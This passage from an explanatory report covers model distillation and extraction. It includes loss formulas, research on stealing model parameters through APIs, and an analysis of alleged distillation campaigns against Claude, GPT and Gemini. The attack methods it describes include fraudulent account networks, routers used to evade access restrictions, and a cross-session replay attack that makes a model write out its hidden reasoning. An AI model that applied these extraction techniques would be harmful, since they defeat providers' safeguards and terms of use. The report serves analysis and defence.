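Here p stands for the teacher's softened probabilities and q for the student's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise. Raising the temperature T shrinks the adjustments to the student by roughly a factor of T², so the loss is multiplied by T² to restore their size. A developer can then combine this loss with ordinary training on correct labels and change T while keeping the relative weight of the two about the same. The 2015 paper uses cross-entropy instead of KL, but the two differ only by an amount that the student cannot change.

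The method worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

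They also distilled ten speech-recognition networks into one, starting from a slightly outdated version of the model behind Android's voice search. The single network kept more than 80% of the group's improvement in classifying short stretches of sound.

Google now sells distillation as a service to its cloud customers, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Researchers often use open-weight models as teachers. Adversarial distillation uses the same training methods, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the AI developers' industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that the practice often breaches the developer's terms of use or licence.

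### Learning from text alone

A developer that distils its own model can read off the teacher's probability for every possible token. A customer of a hosted model usually receives only text, which means one token at each position out of the many that the teacher might have chosen. The copyist then has to minimise a different loss:

−Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_<t)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and y_<t is all the tokens before it. The student reads the prompt and the answer up to that point, and q is the probability it gives to the token the teacher wrote next. If the student gives 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 to the three tokens of a short answer, the loss is 0.92 + 0.11 + 0.69, or about 1.71. Training lowers the loss by making the teacher's tokens more probable. Developers use the same formula to fine-tune a model on answers written by people.

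A small example shows how much information the copyist loses. Suppose that only three words could come next, and that T = 1. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With the teacher's probabilities in hand, a developer can calculate

KL = 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.18

The calculation compares all three words at once, so the training raises the first word and lowers the other two by the right amounts.

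A copyist who sees only text gets just the word the teacher picked. If the teacher picks the first word, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. This is larger than the KL divergence of 0.18 partly because the loss also includes the uncertainty in the teacher's choice. Even a perfect copy could not predict that choice, and its loss would average about 0.80. The present student's would average about 0.99, and the difference between the two averages is the KL divergence, apart from rounding.

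Training on that one word raises its probability, which is correct in this case. But the word contains no information about the other two, and a student trained on it alone would move towards always choosing it. One time in five the teacher picks the second word, and training then raises that word's probability, although the student already gives it too high a probability. These errors cancel out over many samples, and the average adjustment is the same as with the full probabilities.

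The copyist could also just count how often each word appears. The table shows how slowly that works.

| Sampled words | Typical error in the estimate of 0.7 | Chance that the third word never appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0046 | Practically zero |

Reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to a whole distillation campaign. In its analysis, the upper bound on the gap between a student model's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of independent answers.

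Copying is easier than the three-word example suggests. At many positions in ordinary text the next token is almost certain, so one sample gives nearly all the available information. The copyist also doesn't need to ask the same question thousands of times, because answers to different questions contain similar passages and the student learns from all of them together. Any language model can train on plain text, whereas matching probabilities directly requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens or the developer to convert between them.

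### From prompts to a trained copy

The copyist first chooses prompts that call for the abilities to be copied, because the answers can't demonstrate any others. Diao and colleagues distinguish copying one ability, such as mathematics or programming, from copying a model's general helpfulness. Copying general helpfulness usually takes far more answers, since the prompts have to cover many subjects. A copyist with a limited budget will therefore get more from concentrating on one valuable ability.

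Prompts can come from public collections of questions. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of copying a model through text alone, using questions from twelve such collections. Some of the methods only select from existing questions, while others start with a few and generate more with templates and follow-ups. A company that already runs a chatbot can also use its own customers' requests, as Anthropic alleges Xiaomi did.

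The copyist then sends the prompts and stores the answers. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) built a simple version of the whole process with 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 general instructions. The teacher answered each prompt once. Jiang points out that a more careful copyist could send each prompt several times and combine the answers.

Jiang writes that an attacker can replicate a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries costing tens of dollars. This is believable for a narrow skill and a student model that is already good, but much less believable for everything a leading model can do. Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude involved about 15,000 times as many exchanges as Jiang's experiment.

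The copyist then filters the answers, because the student would also learn the teacher's mistakes. The copyist can check a mathematical answer against a known solution and run a program against tests. For *Compress-Distill*, a study of distillation from open-weight models, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct worked solutions from each of two teachers. Essays and advice have no answer key, so the copyist has to rely on another model's judgement or accept some bad examples.

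The copyist then fine-tunes the student on the remaining answers. The student has usually been trained already. Jiang started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model that could already follow instructions, and trained it in three passes over the 10,000 answers. To save computing power, Jiang kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, a common technique called LoRA. "Copy" is a slightly misleading word for the result because much of the student's knowledge comes from its own pretraining. For the same reason, a high score is weak evidence of what distillation added unless someone also tested the student beforehand.

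A weakness of fine-tuning on the teacher's answers is that one error by the student can lead to another. During training, the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, which is mostly correct after filtering. In use, it continues its own text, so an early mistake puts it in a situation that its training examples hardly covered.

To correct this, the copyist can have the student attempt the tasks itself and use the teacher as a grader. There are two common ways to do it:

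- **Preference training** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The copyist may treat the teacher's answer as the better one and the student's as the worse one, or ask the teacher to choose between two of the student's attempts. Training then makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.
- **Reinforcement learning** uses scores. The teacher marks each attempt against a list of criteria, such as whether the result is correct and every step follows. Developers call a model that provides such scores a reward model.

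Anthropic says one developer used Claude as a reward model in this way, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

A score contains much less information than a full answer, but it concerns the student's own mistakes, which the teacher's answers might never have addressed. A well-known risk is that if the teacher consistently overrates long or confident answers, the student will learn to write them whether or not they are better.

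One method compared by Liu and colleagues replaces the grader with a third model, which learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The student is trained to make its answers indistinguishable from the teacher's. The copyist needs only a stock of the teacher's answers, with no further grading from the teacher.

### Why reasoning and tool records are worth more

Suppose a train is due to leave at 14:20 on a 95-minute journey but leaves ten minutes late. A teacher model asked for the arrival time might answer only "16:05". It might also write that the train would normally arrive at 15:55 and that the delay makes it 16:05.

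The short answer gives the student only a few tokens to learn from, and the student has to get from the question to the result in one step. It might learn a misleading pattern, such as that trains arrive a bit under two hours after they leave. The longer answer gives it more tokens and breaks the problem into small operations that also work for other trains. On a new problem, the student can write out similar steps and use its own intermediate results.

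Some final answers include more of the worked steps than others. In Jiang's experiment, removing the worked steps cut the student model's mathematics score by more than half but didn't hurt its programming, probably because a finished program is itself a detailed set of steps.

The reasoning that recent models write before answering is even more useful to someone copying a model, because it often includes failed attempts and the checks that revealed them. People seldom publish these steps in their own work, so they would be hard to find elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum lists distillation from this reasoning among the most urgent methods to address.

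Long reasoning also has drawbacks for the copyist, because training on it takes a lot of computing power and tends to make the student's answers long. Griot and colleagues had two other models shorten the worked solutions to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length. Training ran 2.0 to 7.6 times faster, and the resulting students wrote answers 3 to 19 times shorter than students trained on the full text.

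Records of tool use are valuable for similar reasons. When an AI agent repairs a program, the final result may be two changed lines. The record shows which files the agent opened, which test failed, what it tried first and how it reacted when that didn't work. A student trained on many such records can learn when to use a tool and what to do after an error. Developers normally leave the tools' output out of the loss, because the student only has to read it, not write it.

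These records would also be harder for a provider to hide. The customer's software runs the tools, so the hosted model has to send it every command in full. A copyist can save the commands and their results even if the provider withholds the reasoning between them. This may be one reason copyists seek out such records. Of the three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, one focused on reasoning with tools and another on programming by agents, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

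### Accuracy and fidelity

Researchers had studied how to copy models through their answers for years before anyone accused a chatbot developer of doing it. They call these attacks model extraction, and distillation is one method. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies the attacks by the attacker's goal.

A copy has high accuracy if it gives correct answers, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. If the original names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a copy made for accuracy should answer Canberra, and a copy made for fidelity should answer Sydney. A functionally equivalent copy, the strictest kind, matches the original's output on every possible input. Its weights can still differ from the original's, because a developer can reorder the units inside a network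 without changing its outputs. For the same reason, querying the network can't recover its exact weights.

Accuracy is enough for someone who wants a capable model without paying to develop it. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive theft. Their other motive, reconnaissance, is to prepare an attack on the original model, and it requires fidelity. For example, a spammer with a faithful copy of a spam filter can test messages on the copy in private until one gets through. Rival chatbot developers mainly need accuracy, and would welcome a student model that outperformed its teacher.

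A copyist with plenty of other data can nearly match a model's accuracy using only a few of its answers. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house numbers that they had trained on about 73,000 labelled images. For the copy, they used the same images without the labels and asked the classifier to label just 250 of them. The copy reached 95.8% accuracy, against 97.4% for the original. These conditions were easier than usual, because a copyist rarely has the original's training images.

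Fidelity is harder to get by training. The researchers trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on the original's exact training set. The copies agreed with the original on only about 93.4% of ordinary test images, because random choices during training make each network slightly different. Repeating the original's random choices raised agreement only to 93.7%. Without repeating them, agreement was 67% on images altered to cause mistakes. A student can therefore look like a close copy on everyday questions but behave quite differently on unusual ones.

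These were small image classifiers, so the percentages don't carry over to chatbots. The distinction between a student's ability and its similarity to the teacher still applies, because Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of their six methods changed depending on which one they measured.

### Calculating parameters from answers

Some extraction attacks calculate the original model's parameters instead of training a student model to imitate it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to simple classifiers on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. The researchers had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's.

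These services returned a precise confidence value with each label. For a common type of classifier, that value follows a short formula with one unknown weight for each input feature and one unknown constant. A classifier with ten features therefore has eleven unknowns, which anyone can find by solving the equations from eleven suitable queries. The researchers copied two Amazon models with 650 and 1,485 queries, the larger taking about two and a half minutes. Copying two BigML models of a different type, decision trees, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies matched their originals on every input tested.

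The obvious defence was to return labels without confidence values. The researchers could still copy several types of model almost perfectly, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. This is because, as in the three-word example, a copyist needs many labels or sampled words to learn what one answer with exact probabilities reveals.

Modern language models have billions of parameters in many layers, and nobody has published a way to solve for all of them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows how to recover most of the information in the last layer. This layer turns a list of internal numbers into a much longer list, with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The length of the shorter list is the model's width. Because the layer is linear, the scores for many different prompts are related in a way that reveals both the width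 and the layer itself, except for a transformation that this method cannot determine.

The researchers extracted this layer from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They did not extract that model's layer, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for another. OpenAI had given permission for the experiments, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

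The researchers called it the first theft of precise information about a deployed model of this kind. It had little immediate practical use, and they saw no obvious way to extend it beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. Anyone who wanted a working copy would still have to train a model.

The attack depended on two optional API settings, one that let customers adjust the scores of particular tokens and one that showed them some of the resulting probabilities. Without the second setting, the attack cost about ten times as much. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped showing probabilities for the tokens in a customer's own prompt. These changes also give distillers less useful detail, but they don't prevent distillation, which can work with the text that every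 paying customer receives.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who breaks into a developer's computers and copies the model's weights doesn't need any of these methods. The stolen model behaves like the original on every input, including those no copyist would have thought to try. The thief doesn't have to train a model and needs only software that can load the stolen one and enough hardware to run it.

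A distiller gets an approximation of the original model, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the copy's quality depends on how many answers they collected and how much computing power they can use for training. But the distiller can choose a smaller student that is cheaper to run, and can combine answers from several teachers. Encryption and strict limits on staff access protect a weights file, but they don't stop a customer from saving the answers.

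An intruder who can reach a model's weights may also be able to reach other confidential data on the developer's systems. But Google Threat Intelligence Group says that distillation does not usually put ordinary users at risk, because it doesn't expose their data or disrupt the service. The developer bears the direct loss, because a competitor gets some of the benefit of its research for the price of the queries.

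## The documented distillation campaigns, 2024 to 2026

Most public accusations of adversarial distillation come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government, and most concern Chinese developers. The accusations began with DeepSeek. After the company released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether someone had extracted large volumes of output to help build R1, according to Particle News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google join forces to stop AI model copying*.

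OpenAI made a more specific accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. Just Security quotes the memo's claim that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from US models for distillation. They allegedly got around OpenAI's access restrictions through third-party routers, which forward requests and can hide their origin. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI also complained in the memo about other Chinese model companies and about university laboratories.

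The evasion is more incriminating than the code for collecting outputs, which any business that builds a product on the API has to write. The memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US models, as quoted by Computer Weekly. Even if the accusation is correct, it is little evidence of how DeepSeek trained R1 more than a year earlier.

At about the same time, Google disclosed the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google called the copying intellectual property theft but did not name anyone responsible.

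### Anthropic's eight campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic gave volumes for five more campaigns, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The daily averages in the table are each total divided by the number of days it covers.

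| Reported | Company | Period | Exchanges | Daily average | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – | Tool use, coding, data and image analysis |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – | Programming by agents, tool use |
| September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
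| September | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning |
| September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, cyber abilities |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Programming sessions |

Anthropic counted requests over very different periods, which partly explains why Alibaba's total is so much larger than the others. During the two weeks counted for DeepSeek, it sent requests at about half Alibaba's average rate. DeepSeek's total was roughly 80 times the number of requests Anthropic had attributed to it in February, although better detection may account for some of the increase.

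The number of exchanges is a rough measure of how much training material a company got, because one exchange can be a short answer or a single step in a long programming session, and some of the traffic had other purposes. Alibaba, for instance, used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure and to study new model designs.

In February, Anthropic explained how it had identified each company. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical information attached to each request. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. In some requests, users asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind an answer that was already complete. In others, they asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those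 subjects.

The metadata in Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If accurate, this match is strong evidence that the company was responsible. Moonshot had spread its work over hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models, so the identification of MiniMax depends more on the metadata and the match with its product plans. Anthropic says industry partners saw the same actors on their own services in some of the February cases, but it doesn't name the partners or publish the metadata.

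### Alibaba and the other accusations of September

Anthropic first accused Alibaba in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June 2026. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic alleged that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used almost 25,000 accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June.

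These exchanges overlap with the 151 million in the September report, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. If both were counted the same way, at least 122 million exchanges took place between 6 June and the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Either Alibaba greatly increased its activity around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the older traffic to Alibaba.

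Anthropic says it banned a group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts and that the traffic quickly moved to another group. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic could not assume that all of an account's traffic came from Alibaba. The fixed instruction that Alibaba allegedly put in every request would help separate its traffic from the rest, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the totals.

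Zhipu's campaign was smaller and apparently more specialised. Over ten days, Zhipu used 273 accounts to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, and it had Claude clean up captured reasoning for training its GLM models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it also targeted the cyber abilities of another US company's model, mainly using Claude to grade the answers.

Xiaomi offered its MiMo-V2-Pro model free for a trial period, which it then extended. Most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude came just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to collect programmers' sessions and replay them through Claude. The timing is consistent with this, but free trials are also ordinary marketing, and Xiaomi could have decided to use the sessions only after collecting them.

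In its September report, Anthropic gives no volumes for the other two companies. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them through applications and routing services. A company that gets conversations this way doesn't have to query Claude itself, so a count of its requests would leave out most of the copying.

MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company to resell access to models. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect users' conversations for training. That is plausible, but MiniMax could also have created it to make money from selling access, and Anthropic describes no training data that came from it.

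### Customers' requests relayed to Claude

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of passing off Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded customers' Kimi requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

This would give Moonshot prompts from people doing real work and a stronger model's answers to them. It might also make Kimi look better than it was. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 relayed requests in ten days, sent through a network of 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is about 30,000 a day, compared with an average of 250,000 a day for Moonshot's whole campaign. If the ten days were typical, relaying produced a small part of the traffic.

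Moonshot also wanted the reasoning behind Claude's answers, which Anthropic withholds. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the reasoning so that a customer's software can continue a conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in a new conversation. Anthropic calls this a cross-session replay attack and accuses DeepSeek of using it too.

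DeepSeek was more selective about which customers' requests it relayed. Its software looked for signs that a request came from another company's programming tool, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and sent some of those requests to Claude Opus. People tend to use such tools for long, multi-step tasks, which are valuable for distillation.

The relaying exposed sensitive data to Anthropic. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user was working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence, and the relayed requests contained valid credentials for a government database.

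It seems unlikely that these people knowingly sent such material to an American company, but sensitive content alone doesn't prove that they were misled. The same Anthropic report describes researchers in countries where Claude isn't available, some of them connected to military institutions, who deliberately reached it through resellers. To show that users were misled, Anthropic would need evidence that their requests passed through Moonshot's or DeepSeek's own service. It describes how both relays worked but doesn't publish the records.

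### OpenAI's account of July 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning. The activity began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw about 16,000 requests of one type from more than 4,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts, and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

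The method resembled the one Anthropic describes. OpenAI's service gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software sends back with the next request. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation, sent it in another, and asked the model there to write it out in plain text. They didn't break the encryption or access stored conversations.

The volume was tiny compared with Anthropic's cases, but a copyist may need far fewer examples if each contains a full chain of reasoning. Jiang's small distillation experiment used only 10,000 answers in total. But OpenAI says the attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI did not publish a success rate or identify the models the operators targeted.

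OpenAI says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it doesn't know whether everyone involved belonged to the same group. It didn't say how many of the 15,000 users it had linked to Moonshot. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

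Anthropic's claim that Moonshot used a similar method against Claude makes OpenAI's account more believable. But the two companies share information about distillation, so their conclusions may not be fully independent.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the campaign peaked, so the released model could not have learned from the requests of 24 and 25 July. Reasoning collected on those days could only have helped a later version or a different model. OpenAI describes the earlier activity as low in volume. Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train K3. Moonshot may have done so earlier and in other ways, but the July figures are not evidence of that.

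In November, *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that automated attacks in OpenAI's own tests recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, 54.0% of the time on average. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated safeguards, was 0.2%. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the 54.0% rate suggests that stopping the July campaign had not closed off every way to extract hidden reasoning.

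### What the US agencies claim

The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun, another Chinese developer. StepFun does not appear in Anthropic's reports, and the six do not include Xiaomi or SenseTime, which Anthropic accuses.

The advisory covers more US developers than any company's own report. It alleges that Moonshot drew on versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that StepFun used several Claude and GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model's coding and agent abilities. It dates Alibaba's use of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025, months before the campaign that Anthropic measured. It also says that Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

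Anthropic and OpenAI share their findings with the government, so some of the agencies' information may have come from them. The advisory's agreement with the companies' reports therefore isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

### DeepSeek's release dates

Most of the twelve models on the advisory's DeepSeek list, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. But DeepSeek has reused the names R1 and V3 (the general model R1 was built on) for later versions, and those versions could explain much of the list. The table shows when each version appeared and which of the listed models had become available by then.

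| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed US models newly available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

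Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before R1-0528, and GPT-5 two weeks before V3.1, so DeepSeek could hardly have collected and used much of their output in that time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as the experimental version of V3.2 and two months before the final version, so it could have contributed to the final version.

Later versions don't explain the advisory's end date of mid-2025, though, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after that. The most likely explanation is that the agencies combined findings from different periods under one heading and gave the wrong end date. Such a drafting error wouldn't mean that the distillation never happened.

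It does weaken the case against the original R1, the model that started the argument. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to train R1, and possibly a small version of GPT-4o, if that is what "GPT-4 Mini" means. None of these was a dedicated reasoning model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out in 2024, but it isn't on the list. The list therefore gives little support to the idea that R1 got its reasoning ability from a US reasoning model.

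The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only V3's official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The advisory alleges that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and K3 came out 37 days later. Moonshot had probably finished most or all of K3's pretraining before Fable 5 was released. But five weeks is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them, so Fable 5 could have improved K3 late in its development.

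Moonshot may have had much less time. eWeek reports that Fable 5 was restricted from 12 June, three days after its release. If the restriction cut off the accounts Moonshot was using, it would have had to collect its data in those three days or find another source.

Anthropic's September report doesn't confirm the agencies' claim about Fable 5. It describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Claude Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu abandoned when the model's cyber safeguards interfered. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic left out, but the only published support for their claim is their own statement.

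The Moonshot list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have distilled without a fraudulent account.

As with DeepSeek, the dates for MiniMax conflict. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. The next version, M2.1, followed in December and could have used it.

### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese development

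The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development and not just a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company that sends 1.6 million requests a day clearly values the answers, but the volume doesn't show how much worse its models would be without them.

The six companies also differ a great deal. By Anthropic's figures, Alibaba's average rate was about eight times Zhipu's. They all need a capable model to train on the answers, and building one takes data, computing power and engineering that distillation doesn't replace. The "core" claim would be much stronger if investigators could compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the distilled answers and one without. Only the accused companies could readily make that comparison.

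### Denials and outside evidence

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot made its denial before Anthropic accused it of relaying customers' requests, so the denial doesn't cover that accusation.

DeepSeek has also disputed the account of R1's origins. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, its researchers told the referees that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. The denial does not rule out other uses of OpenAI's outputs, and it doesn't cover DeepSeek's later models.

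US developers have distilled their rivals' models too. In a California court in 2026, Elon Musk was asked whether his company xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok. He said this was a general practice among AI companies and, when pressed, answered "Partly". He did not describe anything like the networks of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges.

Outsiders can check some of the evidence about the Chinese models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a study led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences that used jailbreaks to get models to reveal their origins. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest distillation, but a model can also learn them from the many chatbot conversations on public web pages. They also don't show whether any distillation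 was authorised.

Outside researchers have also shown that the replay method worked. The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes a paper in which eight researchers recovered a model's hidden reasoning by passing its encrypted text to a weaker model. The paper suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to do this, and it also implicated Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI confirmed weaknesses that independent researchers had reported to it. These findings make the companies' accounts technically credible, but they don't show who used the method.

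US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government had found watermarks from US models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer puts into a model's outputs, and traces of it can survive in a model trained on those outputs. Outsiders can't inspect the providers' logs or the agencies' unpublished evidence, but they might be able to test this claim. Many of the accused companies' models are open-weight, so outside researchers could run the watermark test if the government or the US developers published it.

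## What copying transfers, and what happens to the safeguards

Even proof that a company had trained its model on a rival's answers would not show how much the model gained from them. Researchers can measure the gain by training similar models on different data and comparing the results.

### Style and ability

An early experiment of this kind had discouraging results for people trying to copy models. By 2023, several groups had fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and claimed to have nearly caught up with it. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, said it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by making their own copies. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on fewer than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers, collected mostly from public websites.

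The copies imitated ChatGPT's style, but on standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming they did no better than the models the researchers had started from, and sometimes did worse. In a blind comparison, about 70 crowd workers rated some 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The workers had mostly been judging style, because checking the facts would have taken expertise or a lot of time. When asked about a machine-learning method, for example, one copy produced an overview, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

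Copying a narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, and a student model trained only on these came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that type. Starting from a larger model improved general ability far more than adding copied answers did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous set of answers or a much better starting model.

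Large developers now have both more data and stronger models to train on it. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba are more than a thousand times the size of the 2023 collection, and Alibaba's own models are far stronger than the ones Gudibande and colleagues used.

Reasoning models also changed what a student can learn from. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 contained few worked steps, whereas a reasoning model writes out long attempts at a problem. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition after fine-tuning on R1's outputs. The same starting model scored 47.0% after long reinforcement learning without R1's help. A gap that large is hard to attribute to style, although this was authorised distillation, since DeepSeek owned the teacher, and mathematics is easy to distil because a copyist can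 check the answers.

### Exact reasoning compared with summaries

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally see the full reasoning, so a copyist who follows the API's rules has less to train a model on than DeepSeek had for its student. In an internal study published on 20 November 2026, OpenAI measured how much this affects hacking ability.

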